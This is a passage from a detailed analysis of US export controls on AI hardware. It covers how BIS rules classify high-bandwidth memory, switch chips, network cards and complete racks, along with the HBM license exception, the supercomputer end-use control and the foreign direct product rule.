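HBM4 doubles the number of data lines to 2,048. It also allows stacks of up to 16 dies and 64 gigabytes, according to Semiconductor Digest, though capacity has no effect on the calculation. An error in the estimated footprint wouldn't change the result, because an HBM4 stack would have to cover 1,024 square millimeters to stay within the limit.

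BIS said that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the limit, and the figures in the table support this. Even the first generation, which AMD used in gaming cards in 2015, exceeds the limit, while ordinary graphics memory is far below it.

Nvidia's P100, from 2016, comes closest to being a borderline case. It reads each of its four HBM2 stacks at about 183 GB/s, which gives a density of 1.99. For TPP, BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed theoretically possible, but its note on memory has no such instruction, so it is unclear how to classify a stack that is sold at 183 GB/s but could run faster. Few designers would want such slow memory for an AI chip today.

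BIS based the control on memory bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that designers couldn't avoid it by using more, smaller stacks "at little additional cost". Halving both the size and the bandwidth of a stack leaves its density unchanged. Memory bandwidth density counts the area of the whole package, including any empty space, whereas performance density counts only advanced silicon. On a literal reading, an HBM2E stack in a package of 205 square millimeters would no longer exceed the limit. An HBM3E stack would need a package of about 615 square millimeters, the size of an L40's processor die, and very few packages that size fit beside a processor. Enlarging the package could therefore be practical only for older memory, and BIS might not accept it even then.

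### When memory becomes part of a processor

Nearly all HBM is eventually packaged with a processor. In the technical note to 3A090.c, the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes from that paragraph packages that combine memory with a logic chip if "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Exporters instead classify such a package by its TPP and performance density. If it meets neither the upper-tier nor the lower-tier limits, it is outside 3A090 however much HBM it contains.

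Every HBM stack includes a logic die at the bottom, so a seller could describe any stack as a co-packaged chip if the rule had no further condition. BIS therefore still controls HBM that is "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" with a physical layer function, meaning the circuits that send and receive electrical signals. An ordinary base die fits this description, so a stack with one is still controlled as HBM and not treated as a processor.

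BIS doesn't define "dominant function". An H200's dominant function is clearly processing, but memory makers have begun to offer base dies that include some of the customer's own logic. If such a die does part of the arithmetic, its dominant function could depend on whether one judges by silicon area, cost or the buyer's purpose. For a network processor with HBM, the answer depends on whether forwarding data counts as processing.

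BIS explained the exclusion by saying that it was concerned about HBM shipped as a stand-alone product, and that the controls on a finished product were sufficient for memory built into it. For the same reason, it didn't create .z paragraphs for products that contain 3A090.c memory, so a server doesn't become a .z item because of its HBM alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't change this test in its January 2025 rule, but it did make HBM relevant to the presumption for foundries and packagers. From 2027, the rule allows packages without HBM to contain more transistors.

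### Licenses and the exception for older HBM

The license requirement for HBM is narrower than the one for processors. In the December 2024 rule, it applies to shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5, and to shipments anywhere else for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* adds that it extends to software and technology for developing and producing HBM, but not to deemed exports. For shipments to China, BIS presumes approval if the recipient is foreign-owned (for example, a Taiwanese company's plant in Suzhou) and presumes denial if it is Chinese.

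The November 2026 data center control doesn't cover HBM, according to Morrison Foerster. Its threshold is in aggregate TPP, and memory has no TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* removes the need to apply for a license when the density is below 3.3. In the table, only the first generation and HBM2 qualify, and both are several generations old. But the fastest HBM2, at 307 GB/s, would be over the limit, with a density of 3.34, if it has the usual footprint.

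It has these main conditions:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that includes South Korea and Japan, and no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three big HBM makers, all qualify.
- For HBM going to China, the designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly.
- The seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't receive it, and neither can other intermediaries unless the packaging site hired them for freight or customs work.
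- The packaging can't take place at a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that produces advanced-node chips.
- The finished chip must stay within the 3A090 limits, with one temporary exemption.

The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. A site headquartered in the United States or a Country Group A:5 or A:6 destination (A:6 includes Taiwan) must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the memory seller, who counts the HBM units in them before sending them on. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the seller can't forward the chips or ship more HBM to the designer or packager until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't resolve the discrepancy, it must report to BIS within 60 days. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

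Chips that a Chinese packager packages for a Chinese designer must therefore travel to South Korea and back only to have their memory counted. That may not be worthwhile for a cheap chip with old HBM.

The license exception for high-bandwidth memory, section 740.25, still appears to be in force. BIS's online text lists the February 2025 version as current, and Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still includes it. The November 2026 rule removed license exceptions that came with the AI Diffusion Rule, but this one predates that rule by a month. A seller should still check the section before relying on it.

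A temporary general license lets non-Chinese companies have controlled products made in China for use elsewhere, and package chips above the 3A090 limits in China. It also allows HBM in consumer electronics sold anywhere, provided the electronics aren't themselves advanced computing items. For HBM, the license expires on December 31, 2026, unless BIS extends it. BIS described this as a one-year period, although the rule dates from December 2024.

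### From the memory maker to the buyer

The original version of the start-up's inference chip from the previous section reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s. Suppose the start-up is in California and the chip uses four HBM3E stacks at 1,000 GB/s each. A South Korean company makes the stacks and ships them to a packager in Taiwan.

If US law applies to these foreign-made stacks, they fall under 3A090.c when they leave South Korea, with a memory bandwidth density of about 8.3. The shipment doesn't need an HBM license because it isn't going to a D:5 country or to a company from one. The packager then mounts the stacks and the processor on an interposer. The package's dominant function is processing, so the stacks' own classification no longer matters. The chip's TPP and performance density put the package in the upper tier, so the packager needs a license to ship it to Shanghai.

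The start-up's slower version, at 297 trillion operations per second, is outside both tiers. The packager could send it to Shanghai without a license under 3A090, even though it contains four memory stacks that the memory maker would need a license to send there separately. A private letter like the one Nvidia received in April 2025 could still impose a license requirement.

Other changes affect the first shipment, from the memory maker to the packager. The table assumes that the finished chip is the slower version.

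| Change to the example | License needed to ship the HBM? |
|---|---|
| The Taiwanese packager does the work at its plant in Suzhou | yes, unless the temporary general license applies; BIS presumes approval |
| The packager's plant is in Malaysia and its parent is Chinese | yes |
| The plant is in Taiwan, but the memory is for a chip designer based in Shanghai | yes |
| The Taiwanese packager works in Suzhou and the chip uses HBM2 | no, if everyone meets the conditions of the exception |

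If the packager in Taiwan attached the stacks only to an interface die, they would still be 3A090.c memory, and shipping them to Shanghai would require a license.

### Supply to China

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stocking up on Samsung's HBM, mostly HBM2E, because they expected US restrictions. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. BIS then gave sellers until December 31, four weeks after the rule took effect, to comply with the HBM control, which gave Chinese buyers more time to prepare.

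The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. If the estimate is right, the control could do little to limit Huawei's output at first. It did make moving to faster memory harder for Huawei, because stockpiled HBM2E can't be upgraded.

SemiAnalysis also said that a Taiwanese firm was exploiting the co-packaging rule by having HBM2E packaged with a cheap logic chip and shipping the result to China, where buyers could take the package apart and recover the memory. BIS could argue that such a package is still controlled under 3A090.c because its dominant function is memory. But from the outside it looks like a slow processor with HBM, which is a legal product. A numerical test, such as a ceiling on memory bandwidth relative to TPP,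 would be easier to enforce, but it would also catch legitimate designs like the start-up's, which deliberately combine modest processing power with fast memory.

Licensed processors are another source of HBM for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy of January 2026, applications to sell the H200 to China can get case-by-case review. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, and BIS would presume to deny a license to sell those stacks separately to a Chinese company. The stacks are unlikely to end up in Huawei's chips, because they are very hard to remove intact and the H200 is worth more whole.

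Memory makers had limited reason to object to the controls. Samsung was the most exposed, because SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to American customers. South Korea's trade ministry said in December 2024 that its companies could limit the effect by switching to forms of export that the US rule allows. Makers also lose little by giving up Chinese customers when other buyers want all the HBM they can produce. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes much of the estimated 50 percent rise in DRAM prices in late 2025 to AI companies' demand for HBM, which led makers to shift production away from ordinary memory. BIS addressed the risk of disruption mainly through the exception, the temporary license and the presumption of approval for foreign-owned plants. It also extended the public comment period by six weeks, to March 14, 2025.

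The analysts complain that the controls are too weak. AI Frontiers writes that "significant gaps in export policy are helping China catch up". It also says that the United States leads in memory production, which is doubtful for HBM because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. BIS therefore has to control a product that comes mainly from South Korea.

The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on controls on equipment and factories to slow HBM production in China. In December 2024, it added tools that etch the deep holes for through-silicon vias to the control list. It also changed its definition of "advanced-node" DRAM, which determines which Chinese memory plants face restrictions on a wide range of American goods and on help from Americans. The old definition depended on the size of the features on a die and didn't capture HBM, since a maker can stack older dies to get a dense product.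 The new definition used the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mistakenly based the limits in that definition on a theoretical industry roadmap that didn't match real DRAM, and its instructions for measuring density said gigabytes where the limit was in gigabits. An 8-gigabyte HBM2 stack with a footprint of 92 square millimeters holds 0.70 gigabits per square millimeter, well over the limit of 0.288. Measured in gigabytes, its density would have been only 0.09, under the limit. In January 2025, BIS corrected the unit and lowered the limit to 0.20. It also added a test for dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which can identify a die meant for HBM before it is stacked.

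China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, is trying to mass-produce HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. In the same month, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips would use HBM of its own design. One version would have a total memory bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s, and another, planned for late 2026, would have 4,000 GB/s, the same as Nvidia's H20.

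## Switch chips, network cards and complete racks

The two processor tiers of 3A090 are defined by arithmetic performance, so they don't cover a networking chip that only forwards data, however fast its ports are. Such a chip does no multiply-accumulate operations, so its TPP is zero. A networking product can still need a license if it falls under an older entry, ships in the same rack as controlled accelerators, or is going to a supercomputer in China.

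### Port speed and the 3A090 limits

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip, forwards 102.4 trillion bits per second, or 12,800 GB/s in each direction. BIS counted both directions for the 600 GB/s interconnect limit it dropped in 2023, which would put the chip at 25,600 GB/s, about 43 times the limit. But the 2022 entry also required a processing score of at least 4800, so bandwidth alone did not bring a chip under it. The current entry requires a TPP of at least 1600.

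Networking companies had some reason to worry about the 2022 version of the score, because it was unclear which operations counted. A chip that forwards 51.2 trillion bits per second would have scored 4800 if BIS had counted 94 operations on each bit. Switch chips copy most of the data they carry without examining it, so a real one might have scored far lower. Even so, one commenter asked how to classify a component for a router or switch that met the limits.

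The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it hadn't intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it. It added that it wouldn't classify routers or switches in Category 4, which covers computers, so 4A090 wouldn't apply to them. The same rule replaced the old score with TPP, under which chips that only forward data aren't covered.

This reply is more useful to Broadcom than to Nvidia. Nvidia's NVSwitch chips link accelerators within a server or rack, so they are hard to describe as parts for telecommunications equipment. 3A090 doesn't cover them because they do so little arithmetic.

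In the same document, a commenter asked BIS how to calculate a chip's transfer rate, and BIS answered that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But the revised tests contain only TPP and performance density. The answer is probably left over from an earlier draft, and exporters have to follow the text of the entry.

### Switches that add numbers

Some switches can do simple arithmetic, which reduces the data that accelerators have to send when they train a model together. Each accelerator calculates corrections to the model's weights, and the accelerators then add up all the corrections, often by passing partial sums around in a ring. With eight accelerators and 1 gigabyte of corrections each, every accelerator sends 1.75 gigabytes. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends 1 gigabyte and gets the total back. This is called in-network computing. Nvidia's version is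 SHARP, and Broadcom offers something similar in its Tomahawk Ultra chip.

A switch adds numbers with a circuit that has no multiplier, so on a plain reading of the TPP formula its additions don't count. One could argue that an addition is a multiply-accumulate that multiplies by 1, but BIS doesn't address this in its notes.

How additions are counted makes no difference for current products. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's advertised speeds twice, first counting each addition as one operation and then as two, as if it were a full multiply-accumulate.

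| Switch | Additions per second (trillions) | TPP at one operation each | TPP at two operations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSwitch chip (H100 generation) | 0.4 at 32 bits | 13 | 26 |
| NVLink Switch chip (GB200 NVL72) | 3.6 at 8 bits | 29 | 58 |
| Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch | 14.4 at 32 bits (assumed) | 461 | 922 |

The last row is the least certain, because Nvidia's headline figure doesn't include a bit length. It also overstates the score, since the switch contains four chips and the limit applies to each one separately. All these speeds are Nvidia's own claims, which is what BIS asks exporters to use for processors.

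A switch chip would need to do 100 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second to reach a TPP of 1600. A designer could build such a chip, but 3A090 would treat it as an accelerator.

### The other entries

The nearest entry for a chip outside 3A090 is 3A991.p. A chip can meet it by reaching 8 TOPS, but Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* also lists an alternative test, an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s to or from chips other than volatile memory. A Tomahawk 6 has about 170 times that rate, so it would meet the test even if it performed no arithmetic. BIS dropped the transfer rate from 3A090 in 2023, but the only change it described to the tests in 3A991.p was to a technical note on calculating performance, so the transfer-rate test appears to remain there.

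This has little effect on most sales, because BIS controls 3A991.p only for anti-terrorism reasons. The entry itself requires a license for just a few heavily sanctioned countries. Other rules still apply, including those for the Entity List, Russia and military buyers in China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a computer or assembly that contains a chip above the 3A991.p limits goes into 4A994.l, which is also controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

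Finished switches and plain network cards usually fall under 5A991, the lighter of the telecommunications entries, with the same anti-terrorism controls. Some of its limits are very old. For example, it covers interfaces to a shared network that run at more than 33 million bits per second, and one port on a current switch can be more than 10,000 times faster. The entry also covers components for packet-switching equipment, so a Tomahawk could be classified here instead of in 3A991.p. Both entries are for products "not elsewhere specified", so it is hard to tell which one applies, though this doesn't matter for an ordinary sale to a Chinese cloud company.

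The strictest entry specifically for networking equipment is 4A003.g. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. Every modern data center port exceeds that speed (a 400-gigabit port carries 50 GB/s), so coverage depends on what the equipment was designed to do. BIS excludes internal connections such as backplanes, passive equipment such as cables, and the interface devices that give a computer access to a network, which would include most network cards. Equipment that is still covered needs a license for China, on national security grounds, but not for most close US allies.

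InfiniBand switches are harder to classify. Companies use InfiniBand, a networking standard that competes with Ethernet, mainly to build clusters that work on one problem, which is close to the use described in 4A003.g. But InfiniBand also connects storage systems and ordinary servers. When BIS explained in 2023 how the parts of a supercomputer are connected, it mentioned "a high-speed interconnect such as Infiniband or Ethernet", which suggests that it doesn't see much difference in purpose between the two.

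Encryption can move a product out of these entries. Networking equipment goes into 5A002 if the buyer can use it to encrypt data with a strong algorithm. A switch that encrypts only its administrator's login generally doesn't qualify, but one that encrypts the traffic between two buildings does. 5A002 requires a license for every country except Canada, but License Exception ENC covers most commercial sales, sometimes after BIS has reviewed the product. The main restrictions are on sales of powerful network encryption to foreign governments. Mass-market encryption products go into 5A992, which has only anti-terrorism controls.

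### Sorting real products

Makers assign an ECCN to each part number, and resellers normally rely on it. The classifications in the table below are based on the wording of the ECCN entries, so they may differ from the makers' codes.

| Product | Most likely entry | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chip | 3A991.p or 5A991 | usable encryption |
| Ethernet switch built around it | 5A991 | encryption of customers' traffic |
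| Nvidia Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch | 5A991 or 4A003.g | whether it is specially designed to combine computers |
| NVSwitch chip, shipped alone | 3A991.p | whether 4A003.g covers the finished equipment |
| NVLink switch tray, shipped alone | 4A003.g or 5A991 | whether its connections are internal |
| Nvidia ConnectX network card | 5A991, 5A992 or 5A002 | whether the maker has disabled encryption |
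| Nvidia BlueField-3 data processing unit | 5A992 or 5A002 | whether the maker has disabled encryption |
| Nvidia H100 CNX | 4A090.a or a .z paragraph | encryption decides which |

Nvidia sells some ConnectX and BlueField models in two versions, one with encryption enabled and one with it disabled. Only the maker knows for certain whether a buyer could re-enable the encryption, so a reseller has to rely on the maker's classification. The reseller also has to rely on the maker to determine whether a card counts as a mass-market product, because that depends partly on how the maker sells it.

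A data processing unit is a network card with its own processor, which takes over jobs such as encryption and storage traffic from the server. BlueField-3, one such card, has 16 general-purpose Arm cores. If each core does 32 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second, the chip's TPP is about 20, roughly one-eightieth of the lowest 3A090 limit, so its processor doesn't make the card an advanced computing item.

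Nvidia's H100 CNX looks similar from the outside, but it combines a network adapter and an H100 on one card, and the H100 is far above the limit. A seller who thought of it as a fast network card could easily ship it without the required license.

The NVLink switch tray is harder to classify. In a server with eight H100s, the NVSwitch chips connect accelerators inside one computer, so the exclusion for internal connections should apply. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, nine switch trays connect 18 compute trays, each with its own central processors and able to run as a separate computer. A switch tray in that rack combines the performance of 18 computers through links that leave each computer's case. That fits 4A003.g quite well, unless BIS regards the entire rack as one computer. Nvidia's advertising supports that reading, because it describes the rack as acting like a single huge graphics processor.

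### Routers that store packets in HBM

A switch inside a data center needs little memory because it passes data on almost at once. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 has about 165 megabytes of memory on the die, enough for 26 microseconds of traffic at full speed. A router at the end of a long cable needs more, since a distant sender may take milliseconds to respond to congestion. Broadcom therefore put 8 gigabytes of HBM beside its Jericho2 router chip, enough for 13 milliseconds of traffic at 4.8 trillion bits per second.

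The HBM stacks fall under 3A090.c when shipped to the packager, if US law applies to them. Once they share a package with a router chip, 3A090.c may no longer cover them, because it excludes packages whose "dominant function" is processing. A router chip reads the address on each packet, looks up a route, edits the packet and decides when to send it. Engineers call this packet processing, and the memory only supports it.

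The opposite reading is that "processing" in 3A090 means the arithmetic that TPP measures. A router chip can do almost none of it, so the package's main function would be something else. Even then, the package wouldn't automatically count as HBM. To treat it as packaged memory, BIS would have to use the bandwidth and area of the whole package. A package 70 millimeters square with two fast HBM3E stacks has a memory bandwidth density of about 0.5 GB/s per square millimeter, below the limit of 2. BIS could still argue that each stack counts separately, but that would fit poorly with the instruction to measure the package.

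Router chips with HBM are very likely outside 3A090.c. A finished router is even less likely to be covered, because BIS created no .z paragraphs for products that contain HBM. The uncertainty mainly affects chipmakers that sell the chips alone to equipment companies in China, and such a chipmaker might reasonably ask BIS for a ruling before a large order.

### Complete racks: 4A090 and the .z paragraphs

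Paragraph a of 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain at least one chip in the upper tier of 3A090, and paragraph b does the same for the lower tier. One such accelerator is therefore enough to put an entire rack in 4A090. A commenter who asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian products with a single 3A090 chip called this a "see through" rule, in which a part determines the status of the whole product. BIS disagreed, saying that adding the chip changes the technical characteristics of the computer itself.

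A product falls under 4A090 only if it is a general-purpose computer or part of one. BIS tells exporters to first classify a system as if it had no 3A090 chip and no encryption. If the system would belong in Category 4, 4A090 probably applies. BIS gave network security appliances and DNA sequencers as examples of machines outside Category 4.

The .z paragraphs cover many products that 4A090 leaves out. For example, a firewall with an L4 accelerator is a network security appliance, so it isn't in Category 4. Its strong encryption puts it in 5A002, and the L4 moves it to 5A002.z. BIS hinted at this in its reply about routers and switches, when it said that the encryption category "could capture some of these items".

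BIS added .z paragraphs to nine entries in 2023, but not to 5A991. A switch with an L4 and no encryption would be neither a computer nor covered by an entry with a .z paragraph. Few companies would sell such a switch, since nearly all equipment of this kind has some encryption. BIS would also have good reason to look closely at a product sold as a switch if its most expensive part was an accelerator.

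Most AI servers can encrypt data, so many of them carry a .z code instead of 4A090. This confused at least one exporter in 2026, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on sales to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered 4A090.a and the related .z items as well as the chips.

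The numbering also causes mistakes, because the two entries mark the tier differently. In 5A002, the final letter gives the tier, so an item under 5A002.z.1.a contains an upper-tier chip and one under 5A002.z.1.b a lower-tier chip. In 5A992, the final number gives the tier. *Classification Details*, a copy of the entry, lists 5A992.z.1 for the upper tier and 5A992.z.2 for the lower. Exporters must also write the .z classification at the start of the product description in the electronic export filing and put the code on the commercial invoice. Before this requirement, customs officers couldn't tell from a 5A002 filing whether a shipment contained a router or a rack of accelerators.

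#### The same switch, alone or in a rack

The GB200 NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell processors and 18 NVLink Switch chips. As a complete rack, it belongs in 4A090.a or a corresponding .z paragraph, and the license requirement applies to the whole rack, including the switches, power supplies and cables. If the seller later ships a spare switch tray, which contains no 3A090 chip, it has to classify the tray separately. The tray may need a license for China under 4A003.g, or its own entry may require none.

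Under the older entry, 4A003.g, BIS lets sellers use a license exception for some countries only if they ship the equipment as part of a computer system. The system must either need no license or qualify for an exception for computers, and the equipment must qualify for that exception too. A switch sold with ordinary servers can therefore face fewer restrictions than the same switch sold alone, while one sold with accelerators faces more.

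A rack shipped with its switches installed but without its accelerators wouldn't contain a 3A090 chip, but the seller would still need a license to ship the accelerators later. Instructions for installing them could also be controlled, because BIS controls technology "required" for a computer to reach the 3A090 limits, and it said in 2023 that even inserting a card in a slot can count as development or production.

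Racks also count toward the November 2026 data center control, which has an aggregate TPP threshold of 12,000,000. Each GB200 NVL72 adds 2,880,000, so four racks serving a Chinese company stay just under the threshold, and a fifth takes the total over it. Switches on their own aren't among the items Morrison Foerster lists as covered, and they add nothing to aggregate TPP.

BIS also counts "linked data centers" together if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three racks in Tokyo and two in Osaka could therefore cross the threshold together. To have the sites counted separately, the operator would have to separate their workloads. Long-distance network equipment would be evidence that the sites form one system, even if the equipment itself needs no license.

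### The supercomputer control

Some networking products need a license only because of how and where they will be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a license for certain items if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. These include items used to build, operate, install, maintain or repair the supercomputer, or to make components that will go into it.

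BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Racks 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet would fill that volume. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. The H20 does very little 64-bit arithmetic, but about 4,550 H20s reach the 32-bit threshold, even though 3A090 doesn't cover the chip.

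A cluster that reaches either limit is a supercomputer no matter who made its processors, so American companies may need a license to supply the network for a cluster of Chinese accelerators. The control probably matters most for networking in this case, because the 3A090 limits don't stop a Chinese company from connecting its own accelerators with American switches.

The control covers only certain entries. For chips, they are 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. For computers, assemblies and components, BIS replaces the first two with 4A003 and 4A004. The telecommunications entry 5A991 isn't on either list, so the choice of code, which hardly matters in an ordinary sale, now decides whether the seller needs a license:

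- A Tomahawk classified as 3A991.p needs a license for a Chinese supercomputer. The same chip classified as 5A991 doesn't need one under this control.
- A network card with mass-market encryption falls under 5A992 and needs a license. A version with the encryption permanently disabled may fall under 5A991, and then it doesn't.

Removing encryption doesn't obviously make a network card less useful in a supercomputer. BIS seems to have picked the entries that usually contain processors and servers, and whether those entries cover a given networking product is mostly accidental.

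It is also unclear whether a switch in its own box is a "component" of the supercomputer. BIS's closest guidance is a contradictory reply about storage systems in separate enclosures. BIS says that such a system isn't controlled because it "is not a computer or component of a computer", but in the next sentence says that it does consider the system a component for this purpose. The rest of the reply is about chips that go into servers that go into supercomputers, and doesn't address a switch that sits between servers. A cautious exporter would assume that the switch counts, especially since BIS regards a high-speed interconnect as typical of a supercomputer.

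#### How much a seller has to know

In response to one commenter, BIS agreed that equipment for the office network of a company that makes supercomputers falls outside the control if the company doesn't use it to develop, produce, run or maintain the supercomputers. But it told exporters to look at how the office network relates to any prohibited activity. When another commenter suggested that networking devices merely present in a facility shouldn't count, BIS answered that it takes "an expansive view" of what development and production include.

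Sellers also can't easily tell whether a cluster is large enough. A commenter pointed out that an operator can buy a system below the limit and quietly expand it with another supplier's equipment. BIS doesn't expect sellers to get a signed statement from every computer user in China, but sellers do have to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. An order for several thousand identical 400-gigabit network cards would be a reason to ask about the size of the cluster.

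No license exception applies when a license is required. BIS normally presumes denial, but it presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of them. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside this control does the same job. Case-by-case review could help sellers of ordinary Ethernet equipment, which several Chinese companies also make, more than sellers of NVSwitch chips, which have no direct substitute.

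BIS could also use "is informed" letters to restrict 5A991 products for a known supercomputer without amending the list.

### Should BIS control cluster networking directly?

The House Select Committee's proposal of August 2025 would have added an accelerator's interconnect speed to a combined threshold, but it would not have covered switches. Controlling networking equipment directly would require a threshold for that equipment.

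The best evidence for such a control comes from Huawei. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical links to connect 384 Ascend 910C chips to one another at high speed. Each chip reaches about 0.78 petaflops at 16-bit precision, less than a third of what a Blackwell processor does, but the whole system reaches about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the Huawei system used 6,912 optical transceivers and nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's rack. In September 2025, Huawei announced a larger system with 8,192 of its next-generation chips, planned for late 2026.

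CloudMatrix shows that a company with weaker chips can make up for them with more chips and a very good network, if it can afford the electricity. Limits on individual chips, like those in 3A090, don't address this. If Huawei had to use slow links, much of the extra computing power would go unused in work that requires all the chips to exchange data constantly.

The same example is also the best argument against a new control. Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, designed the network itself, and Chinese companies are among the leading producers of optical transceivers. Huawei has also been on the Entity List since 2019, so American companies already need a license to sell it any product subject to the EAR, including a 5A991 switch. New limits on networking equipment would mainly affect Chinese cloud companies that aren't on that list and still buy from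 Broadcom or Nvidia.

A limit on switch capacity would also be fairly easy to get around. A chip with 51.2 trillion bits per second of capacity can serve as a switch with 128 ports of 400 gigabits each. Two layers of such switches, 192 chips in all, connect 8,192 accelerators at full speed. If BIS restricted those chips and allowed only ones with a quarter of the capacity, a buyer could connect the same 8,192 accelerators with three layers:

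| | 51.2 trillion bits per second | 12.8 trillion bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per chip (400 gigabits) | 128 | 32 |
| Layers of switches | 2 | 3 |
| Switch chips needed | 192 | 1,280 |
| Most chips a packet passes through | 3 | 5 |

The buyer needs nearly seven times as many chips, 50% more cables, and more power, and each message takes slightly longer. These are real drawbacks, but they might not deter a buyer whose cluster has accelerators worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This resembles enlarging a die to get under the performance density limit.

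BIS could instead limit the speed of each port, which is harder to avoid by adding chips. But an accelerator can use several ports at once, and the estimate for the H800 suggests that moderate cuts to link speed do limited harm. A port limit would have to be very low to slow training much, and it would then cover equipment that banks, hospitals and phone companies use every day.

The narrowest option would be to control only switches that link accelerators into one tightly connected group, such as Nvidia's NVLink switches. These have few other uses, and BIS could leave ordinary Ethernet alone. BIS might not need a new entry, since a published ruling that 4A003.g covers NVLink switch trays would achieve most of this for China. But the boundary between these switches and Ethernet switches is disappearing. Broadcom designed Tomahawk Ultra to link accelerators into such groups over Ethernet,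 so BIS would again have to decide what a chip is for, as it does when it separates data center chips from gaming cards.

Extending the supercomputer control to 5A991 would require no technical boundary, because that control depends on the customer's machine and not on the switch. It would remove the odd result for network cards with disabled encryption and would not affect sales for ordinary networks. But a supercomputer is defined by its 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and a cluster of chips that work mainly with 8-bit numbers might never meet that definition. BIS would also have to rely on sellers to find out how large a Chinese customer's cluster is.

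## How the foreign direct product rule reaches chips made abroad

Most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. An accelerator can go from a packager in Taiwan to a server factory in Malaysia and then to a data center in Norway without entering the United States. It is a foreign-made product even if engineers in California designed it.

The foreign direct product rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over chips made abroad by manufacturers that use US technology. The rule has several versions, all in section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations, and paragraph (h), the advanced computing rule, covers AI chips. BIS wrote in December 2024 that it had added this version in October 2022 because manufacturers outside the United States make many of the controlled chips with US software, technology or tools.

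### Which products the advanced computing rule covers

The April 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets conditions for both the product and its destination. The product must be an item in 3A090 or 4A090, a chip or computer in the related .z paragraphs, or technology for developing or producing 3A090 or 4A090 items.

The product must also depend on American technology in one of two ways:

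- It is the "direct product" of certain listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR.
- It comes from a foreign plant that is itself the direct product of certain listed US-origin technology or software, or that has a "major component" of which this is true.

BIS defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software, such as a layout file that an engineer draws with American chip design software. A major component is equipment "essential" to making the item, including equipment for testing it. This can include equipment made outside the United States. For example, a machine built in Japan from American designs counts because it is the direct product of US technology.

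A single machine made with US technology is enough to meet the rule's technology condition. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the world's equipment for etching silicon, depositing thin films and inspecting wafers, and no leading foundry operates without it. So in practice, nearly every chip that meets the 3A090 limits also meets the technology condition. The rule covers all of 3A090, including HBM stacks under 3A090.c that a South Korean company makes with American tools.

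Companies can misread the plant test. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling more than 7 million drives to Huawei without licenses. According to BIS, Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacturing when it should have considered the whole process. The case concerned an older version of the rule, aimed at Huawei, that has the same plant test.

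A buyer usually can't inspect a foundry's machines. BIS therefore offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR in certain transactions. The certificate is optional, and BIS doesn't regard it as the only check a company should make.

### From China to the whole world

The destination condition has changed more than the product condition.

| Start of the version | Destinations covered |
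|---|---|
| October 2022 | China |
| November 2023 | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except close partners in A:5 or A:6; anywhere else if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country |
| January 2025 | anywhere in the world |

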